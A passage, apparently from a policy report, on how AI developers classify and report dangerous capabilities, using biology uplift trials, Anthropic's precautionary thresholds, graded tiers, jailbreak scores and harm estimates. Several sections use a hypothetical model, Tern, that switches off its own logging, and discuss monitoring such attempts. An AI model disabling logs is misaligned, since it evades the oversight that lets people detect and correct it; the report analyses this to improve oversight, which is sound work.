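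Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). In the group with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent in the other group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

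This is weak evidence of a small benefit, and it doesn't show that there was no benefit. The researchers planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Many participants also used the models poorly. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

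The whole interval is below 2.8, the level Anthropic had called acceptable. Since Anthropic took that figure from an analysis of real-world risk, a reporter could argue that the laboratory trial ruled the capability out. But Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because more skilled users, better tools or newer models might do much better.

A trial conducted entirely on screen gave a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer. The one exception was a virology test for which both groups received the key scientific paper, where the group without AI did slightly better, scoring 58 per cent against 53 per cent for the group with AI. A developer could therefore truthfully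 report high or low uplift by choosing which test to use.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds had been "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but it could not make a strong argument from those results that the risk was high either. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". A laboratory trial did not resolve the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

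Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewriting of its policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months after the precautionary decision. He had expected a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to persuade governments to act. In practice, he wrote, there was a potentially vast gap between the point where a company can no longer show that a model is safe and the point where it can show that the model is dangerous.

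Anthropic extended the classification of Opus 4 to its successors. According to its *Risk Report* (2026), any model with similar or greater general capabilities received ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic saved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models, whose classification was less obvious, so the report's row for Claude Opus 4.6 gives Opus 4's planning result. This is a sensible way to allocate safeguards, but it means several later classifications added no new trial evidence about whether the capability was present.

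The report also does not distinguish clearly between ruling a capability in and ruling it out. It uses "ASL-3 threshold" for both the 2.8 times figure in the planning trial and the 0.8 figure in the virology tasks. In 2025, 2.8 times had been the upper limit of acceptable risk, while 0.8 had been the point at which a task counted as evidence that the capability was present. A reader who did not know this would think the two thresholds meant the same thing.

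Anthropic later reached firmer conclusions about newer, more capable models, though nobody had settled the question for Opus 4. *CB Threat Models*, an outsider's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that the model had probably crossed the threshold for helping novices make known weapons. By June 2026, according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, Anthropic had concluded that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models met that threshold.

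The change is hard to explain with any one number. *Section 2* of the notes on Mythos Preview gives average scores in a virology trial of 0.68 with the model and 0.27 for the control group. That ratio, about 2.5, is almost exactly Opus 4's ratio in the planning trial. The two trials were different, and people using Mythos Preview made fewer critical mistakes than those using Opus 4.6, so the firmer conclusion may well be right. But the ratio alone gives no reason to classify Mythos Preview and Opus 4 differently.

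### From fixed levels to arguments

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, set fixed AI Safety Levels, each with a list of required safeguards. Version 2.0, in October 2024, dropped the tests specified in advance and required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced the lists for future levels with a requirement to make a "strong argument". For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should argue that using or stealing the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic still uses the AI Safety Levels to describe the safeguards it already has.

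This lets a developer argue that its classifiers make misuse unlikely without knowing whether the model could help a novice if the classifiers were removed. Anthropic's risk reports must still discuss whether the company believes it has crossed each threshold, but the argument depends less on the answer.

The new approach adapts more easily to new evidence but is harder to apply consistently. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy warns that one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Anthropic would prefer third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate. In the meantime, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies review them. Version 3.2 took a small step in this direction by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

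Anthropic's February risk report argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section with access to additional private material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. On biology, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic relied on human-intensive evaluations to conclude that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Another company could consult different experts and reach a different conclusion.

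### Yes, precautionary yes, or three answers

A developer in the zone of ambiguity could report a plain yes or no, flagging only the capabilities it has shown a model to have. It could report a precautionary yes, flagging every capability it cannot rule out. Or it could give one of three answers for each capability: shown, not ruled out, or ruled out. The table applies these options to Anthropic's conclusions about help for novices.

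| Model | Plain yes or no | Precautionary yes | Three-way report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No | No | Ruled out |
| Claude Opus 4 | No | Yes | Not ruled out |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Yes | Yes | Shown |

The plain answer groups Opus 4 with Sonnet 4, even though Anthropic was much less sure about Opus 4. The precautionary answer groups it with Mythos 5, so readers can't see that the evidence became stronger over the following year.

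If the same flag covers both capabilities that developers have demonstrated and those they could not rule out, a count of flags is hard to interpret. Suppose an authority receives 20 flags, four for demonstrated capabilities and 16 for capabilities not ruled out. A year later, new trials demonstrate the capability in four of the 16 cases. The number of demonstrated cases has doubled, but the authority still counts 20 flags. It also cannot tell whether a company with many flags has dangerous models or just cautious staff.

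If a company reports, only as a precaution, that a model has crossed a capability threshold, other companies and governments have little reason to act. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade them to adopt safeguards too. But a competitor can fairly reply that Anthropic has shown only that it is uncertain, and a government usually needs better grounds than one company's caution to impose costs on every developer. Anthropic itself concluded that its internal uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action across the industry.

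The three-way report would also have prevented the disagreement about Tern. The trial was too small to settle the question, so Lind and Okoro could both have reported "not ruled out". They might still disagree about other cases, because a three-way report has two boundaries, and each needs a standard of proof. Given Sonnet 4's middling virology scores, for example, two reporters could easily disagree about whether to report "not ruled out" or "ruled out".

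How long a model stays in the middle category depends on the type of capability. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding on Astra's cyber capability in 25 days. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that designs some of the tests Anthropic uses, argues in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological capability is harder to observe and measure and has a less clearly defined threshold.

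### How much precaution

The case for precaution rests on how much harm a missed capability could cause. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. If a developer thought its model had only a one in ten chance of having this effect, the model would still add 1,200 expected deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, but classifiers would justify their cost even if they prevented only a small part of that harm.

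Some researchers think that even "not ruled out" understates the danger. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments may create a false sense of security because they put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from text. The low completion rates in the laboratory trial suggest that practical work is still a serious obstacle for most novices, although participants grew cells more successfully than the trial's researchers had expected.

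Requiring proof of danger also favours the developer. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that a developer needs evidence about nearly every step of making a weapon to conclude that a model has crossed a biorisk threshold, but can cite a single missing step to conclude that it has not. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons but still added protections against them.

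Critics of precautionary flags worry that people will stop paying attention to them. Karnofsky thought that if Anthropic had slowed down on its own without compelling evidence, most people would have seen it as crying wolf. He also said that under the old policy, flagging a model at the next level could have forced the company to pause, which created enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the capability. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Still, a precautionary rule is less cautious than it looks if the consequences of a flag make developers more willing to rule out dangerous capabilities.

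A developer that sets its own standard of proof can also change it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3, then released Opus 4 without publicly defining ASL-4. Anthropic's policy changelog shows that the company had formally dropped a commitment of this kind in March 2025, two months before the release. Anthropic disclosed the change but did not need outside approval to make it.

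A precautionary flag does not guarantee that the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access, from May 2025 to April 2026.

Precaution is still a good reason to turn on safeguards, since waiting for proof could be disastrous, but it is a poor basis for recording what a model can do. Anthropic could have applied the same safeguards to Opus 4 while reporting the capability as "not ruled out". The report could have listed the uplift of 2.53 times against a limit of 2.8, the laboratory trial under way and a date for reviewing the answer. If that date had passed without a decision, readers would have known that the safeguards were still a precaution.

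## Levels, scores and ranges in place of a yes or no

A report of "not ruled out" describes the evidence about a model, but not how capable the model probably is. Two models could both receive it even if one seems to raise a novice's chance of success by 5 percentage points and the other by 40. To keep more of this information, companies, regulators and researchers have proposed reporting a level, a score, an estimate of harm or a rate of change.

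### Google's Tracked and Critical levels

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released in April, uses two kinds of level. A Critical Capability Level is the smallest set of capabilities that would let a model without safeguards cause severe harm in a way Google has foreseen. A Tracked Capability Level, new in this version, is a lower level for significant but not severe harm. In an update to the company post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated the same day as version 3.1, Flynn, King and Dragan write that the new level should help Google spot less extreme risks sooner.

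For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, both levels concern uplift to people with low to medium resources, compared with a world without generative AI. A model reaches the Critical level if this uplift results in "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the Tracked level if it results in a "material risk of CBRN attacks that could result in significant but not severe harm".

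These two descriptions differ in more than degree, so a model could fit neither. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an attack that would kill 10,000 people, which is 10 expected deaths a year. A reporter who thinks "severe scale" refers to the attack would place the model at the Critical level, but one who thinks it refers to the expected harm might decide that 10 deaths a year is too few. The Tracked level, read literally, would not cover the model either, because the attack would be severe. Google would surely not treat such a model as harmless, but the wording allows a reporter to place it below both levels.

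Google also sets an alert threshold below each Critical level to flag a model that might reach the level before the next full assessment. If an alert proves premature, Google may move the threshold, so alerts in different years' reports may not mean the same thing.

Before releasing a model at either level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. The Critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. When deciding whether to release the model, Google may consider whether other companies' models are similarly capable and less well protected. It is better to make this comparison in the release decision than in the definition of the level, because the model then keeps its classification even if the comparison makes release acceptable.

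The extra Tracked level is less useful to outsiders. Google aims to inform governments if a model at a Critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it states no similar aim for Tracked levels. It also has no Tracked level for cyberattacks.

The other Tracked level is for stealth and situational awareness, meaning the ability to get around basic oversight and to use details of the setting where the model is running. A model reaches it when these abilities are strong enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Tern disabled its log, which would count towards this level. A model can reach the level either because it is very capable or because Google's tests are inconclusive, and the label doesn't show which.

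### Tiers, hazard levels and zones

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to define tiers for each of four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though companies may add propensities or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. This avoids what happened with OpenAI's cybersecurity scale, which had no higher level left once Astra reached Critical. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached.

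Because each company writes its own tiers, a model in one company's third tier may be less capable than a model in another's second. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies set one scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

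The proposal is based partly on the US Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, which depend largely on how much of each radioactive material a facility holds. Inspectors can measure that amount and agree on it. AI has no equivalent measure, since even training computation is a poor guide to what a model can do. A government scale would make the labels comparable, but the agencies would still have to choose the tests.

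Another approach divides the path towards a dangerous capability into zones. Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix proposed this in 2024 for what they called precursory capabilities, which a model is likely to acquire on the way to a dangerous one. Developers would report each precursor to government AI safety institutes as soon as internal tests revealed it, before releasing the model. The institutes would protect the information more tightly as models moved through the zones towards a red line.

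Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly uses green, yellow and red zones. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning, and crossing the red line means the risk is intolerable. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone. The early-warning line therefore added a second threshold at which test results could be inconclusive.

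Zones also depend on models acquiring abilities in the expected order, which does not always happen. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Irregular's Hard challenges than on its Easy ones. A developer who watched only for the easier ability could miss the harder one.

### Adding up a score

A composite score combines several judgements into one number. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cybersecurity. It rates jailbreaks, or techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, but a drafter could use the same method to rate a model's capabilities. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

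| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by an expert | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

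Assessors add the scores to reach a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other components can raise or lower the result. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

Very different jailbreaks can have the same total score. Of the 192 possible combinations with a capability gain above zero, 34 add up to 6. One describes a jailbreak with the highest gain and scope that only a well-funded expert could find and use (3, 3, 0, 0). Another describes a jailbreak that gives a small gain on a few tasks but is easy to find and use (1, 1, 2, 2). A security team would want to respond to these two very differently, so a report should give all four scores with the total.

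Reporters can also disagree on any of the four components. If two reporters agree on each component 80 per cent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will give the same four scores only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Users of CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, had similar trouble agreeing on its inputs.

Disagreement about capability gain matters most, and the two ends of its scale use different comparisons. A score of 0 depends on how the jailbreak compares with other available tools, while a score of 3 depends on how the jailbroken model compares with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak that completely unlocked a weak model could fit both descriptions. The right score is presumably 0, because a jailbreak with no gain over other tools is meant to have a minimal rating, but a careful assessor could choose 3.

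A zero can also depend on when the capability is scored. In July 2026, Anthropic illustrated this with its own draft scale, which has four very similar components, using the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have had a high capability gain. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak has a gain of zero. Under Anthropic's draft, scoring then stops and the jailbreak is rated "Informational", the lowest level.

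This is sensible for a team deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because blocking a jailbreak does little good if an attacker can get the same help from a free tool. But the score is misleading as a record of what models can do. A jailbreak that unlocks expert-level hacking in 2028 could score 0 if every other model offers the same help by then, and a reader comparing that score with one from 2026 might think the danger had gone away.

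A report could prevent this mistake by stating when the comparison was made and with which tools, and by adding a second score against a fixed baseline. Developers would still need to agree on that baseline, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes this as an open question.

### Estimating expected harm

A developer could instead estimate the harm directly. For each type of attack, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts a year (N), the probability of success (P) and the average harm from a success (h), once with AI and once without. They then multiply the difference between the two results by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, lower when access is restricted, and can be higher when anyone can download the model.

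As an example with invented numbers, suppose criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year against small firms. In each attempt they try a deceptive email, which works 20 per cent of the time, and a software flaw, which works 10 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, at least one method works 28 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Once inside, criminals complete the attack 20 per cent of the time. With AI, they make more attempts, and the email works 25 per cent of the time and the flaw 20 per cent, so they get in 40 per cent of the time.

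| | Without AI | With public access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (N) | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Chance of getting in | 28% | 40% |
| Chance of completing the attack once inside | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of success (P) | 5.6% | 8% |
| Harm per success (h) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $112 million | $192 million |

The model adds $80 million a year in harm. If restricting access to vetted customers had an exposure factor of 0.1, the added harm would fall to $8 million. If posting the model for download had a factor of 1.5, it would rise to $120 million. The factor has to apply only to the added harm, because multiplying the whole $192 million by 0.1 would give $19 million, which would mean that releasing the model to vetted customers prevented most of the ransomware that existed before it.

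The result is very sensitive to the inputs because it is the difference between two large numbers. If the chance of success with AI were 6 per cent instead of 8, the added harm would be $32 million, and at 10 per cent it would be $128 million. A developer that knew only that the chance was between 6 and 10 per cent should report the whole range of $32 million to $128 million, since "$80 million" alone would imply much more precision than the evidence supports.

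Most of the inputs in Anterola and colleagues' own calculation are guesses, as they make clear. The starting figure of $500 billion a year for cybercrime comes from outside research that combined surveys of British and American victims with spending on security. Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide that total among ten types of attack, how many attempts AI would add, how often those would succeed and how much each kind of release would change exposure. They adjusted the figures for the ten types to add up to $500 billion, so the matching total is not evidence that the individual figures are right.

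These choices affect where the harm appears to come from. About 73 per cent of the estimated $67.9 billion in added harm comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing and ready-made malware. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI, which is probably most effective against these attacks. If it prevented three-quarters of the harm they cause, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

A yearly total also differs from the harm covered by California's SB 53, which must come from a single incident. Anterola and colleagues accept that their comparison with the law's $1 billion figure is only rough. A developer could report billions of dollars in expected harm under their method and correctly conclude that the statute did not apply.

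Expected harm is still useful because it is the only one of these methods that combines a model's ability with the way its developer releases it. It also makes people who disagree identify which number they disagree about. For biology, though, the researchers concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a threshold, and they did not assign values to the number of attacks or the harm from each. If a reporting form had required a figure, developers would have had to make one up.

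### Reporting abnormal change

Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in harms that never stop completely, an idea they borrow from financial regulation. Banks expect some fraud every year and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would similarly set tolerances for the rate, severity or distribution of a problem.

Under the proposal, developers would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and only then set tolerances. The order matters because companies currently measure different things. OpenAI has counted ChatGPT users with mental health risk factors, while Anthropic has measured how often conversations with Claude have the potential to disempower users. The two measures overlap, but nobody can combine them into one rate or use one to check the other.

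Suppose Tern's developer monitors a million sessions a week and normally finds about 20 in which Tern tries to switch off logging. If sessions are independent, the weekly count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 (the square root of 20). The developer could set the tolerance three standard deviations above the average and report any week with 34 or more attempts. Chance alone would produce such a week about once in 370 weeks, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 13 per cent.

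This rule could miss a slow increase if the developer kept updating the baseline. If the true rate rose by 2 per cent a week and the developer compared each week with the average of the previous four, the expected count would be about 5 per cent above the baseline. After a year, the rate would have risen 2.8-fold, probably without setting off an alarm. If the baseline stayed at 20, the expected count would pass 34 after about 27 weeks. Gomez and colleagues would also make sustained increases reportable, which should catch this case if the period is long enough.

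Tolerances fit propensities and misuse better than capabilities. A developer can count how often Tern disables a log, and the count may change from week to week. But Tern already had its ability with viruses when the developer first tested it, so there was no earlier result to compare it with. Checking only for change would also miss a rate that was bad from the start and stayed the same, as it would if Tern had disabled its log in half of all sessions since its release.

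For this reason, a tolerance should come with an absolute limit. Setting either will be difficult for rare events, because too few AI incidents have been recorded so far to establish a reliable baseline. Developers hold most of the data on everyday use, and if each sets its own baseline, the same increase could be reportable at one company and normal at another.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

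In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity as one of several shared measures. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. If these probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8.

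Perplexity has some advantages for reporting. It is easy to measure, nobody has to grade the answers, and it usually improves smoothly as models improve. Results from Zhengxiao Du and colleagues suggest that it may also help predict when other abilities will appear.

Comparing perplexity between companies can mislead because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and has a perplexity of 8, while another splits it into 200 tokens and has a perplexity of 12. The second model predicts the passage slightly better despite its higher perplexity, because it encodes the passage in 200 × log₂12 ≈ 717 bits, while the first takes 250 × log₂8 = 750. Developers should therefore report bits per character, on text that none of the models saw in training.

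Even a fair comparison of perplexity would reveal little about a particular danger. A developer could remove virology papers from the training data and barely change a model's perplexity on ordinary text. Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements from better tools or more computing time per answer, and training a model to act as an assistant can make its perplexity worse while making the model more useful. Regulators could use perplexity to compare general progress or choose which models to test first, but they would still need to test what a model can do with viruses or browsers.

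### More boundaries and one legal duty

Finer levels give readers more information but create more borderline cases. Suppose models are spread evenly along a capability scale from 0 to 100, and Lind and Okoro, reading the same evidence, always score a model 5 points apart. With one dividing line on the scale, they would classify about 5 models in 100 differently, and with four lines, about 20. Counting identical labels would therefore make the finer scale look much less consistent, even though their scores are 5 points apart in both cases.

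That conclusion would be unfair, because a disagreement between the third and fourth of five levels is much smaller than one between "dangerous" and "not dangerous". The number of lines that have legal consequences matters more. If only one of the four triggers a duty to notify the authorities, Lind and Okoro still disagree about notification for only 5 models in 100, and the other lines give the reader extra detail without adding disagreements about notification. If each line triggers its own duties, all 20 disagreements have legal consequences.

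Every graded method still needs at least one reporting threshold, since a company either has to file within 72 hours or does not. When the result is a range, the law also has to specify which end to compare with the threshold. In the ransomware example, the added harm was between $32 million and $128 million. If the threshold were $100 million, the company would have to report only if the law used the upper end.

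The upper end of the range is the better choice for a duty to notify. An unnecessary report does little harm, and the rule gives developers a reason to run larger trials, because more data usually narrow the range. Under a rule based on the lower end, a developer could avoid reporting by running a trial too small to show anything. The lower end makes more sense for a power to halt a release, where a mistake does much more harm.

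### A sample report entry

Suppose Tern's developer adopts two levels for help with biological weapons. A model reaches Level 1 if it outscores practising virologists on the written test, and Level 2 if it raises novices' success in a laboratory trial by at least 10 percentage points. It reaches a level only if its whole 95 per cent range is above that level's threshold. The developer must notify the authorities unless the whole range for Level 2 is below the threshold. The entry for Tern might look like this, with some invented details about the tests.

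| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | Help for novices with biological weapons |
| Written test | 71% (142 of 200 questions); range 64 to 77%. Virologists' average: 54% |
| Laboratory trial | Uplift of 25 percentage points (5 of 12 succeeded with Tern, 2 of 12 without); range −11 to 54 |
| Test conditions | Final version before release, with refusals and filters switched off. Written test: one attempt per question, no internet. Trial: both groups had the internet, with other chatbots blocked |
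| Indicators met | Written test: yes. Laboratory trial: unsettled |
| Exclusions claimed | None. Published papers contain most of the facts in Tern's answers, but not its corrections to volunteers' work |
| Resulting level | Level 1: shown. Level 2: not ruled out |
| Duty to notify | Yes, because the developer has not ruled out Level 2 |
| Next review | After a larger trial, or after any change to the model or its tools |

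Lind and Okoro would fill in most of this entry the same way, although Okoro might still claim the availability exclusion. The entry would also be easy to update. If the developer repeated the trial with 240 volunteers and found the same success rates, the uplift range would narrow to about 14 to 36 points, and the answer for Level 2 would change from "not ruled out" to "shown".
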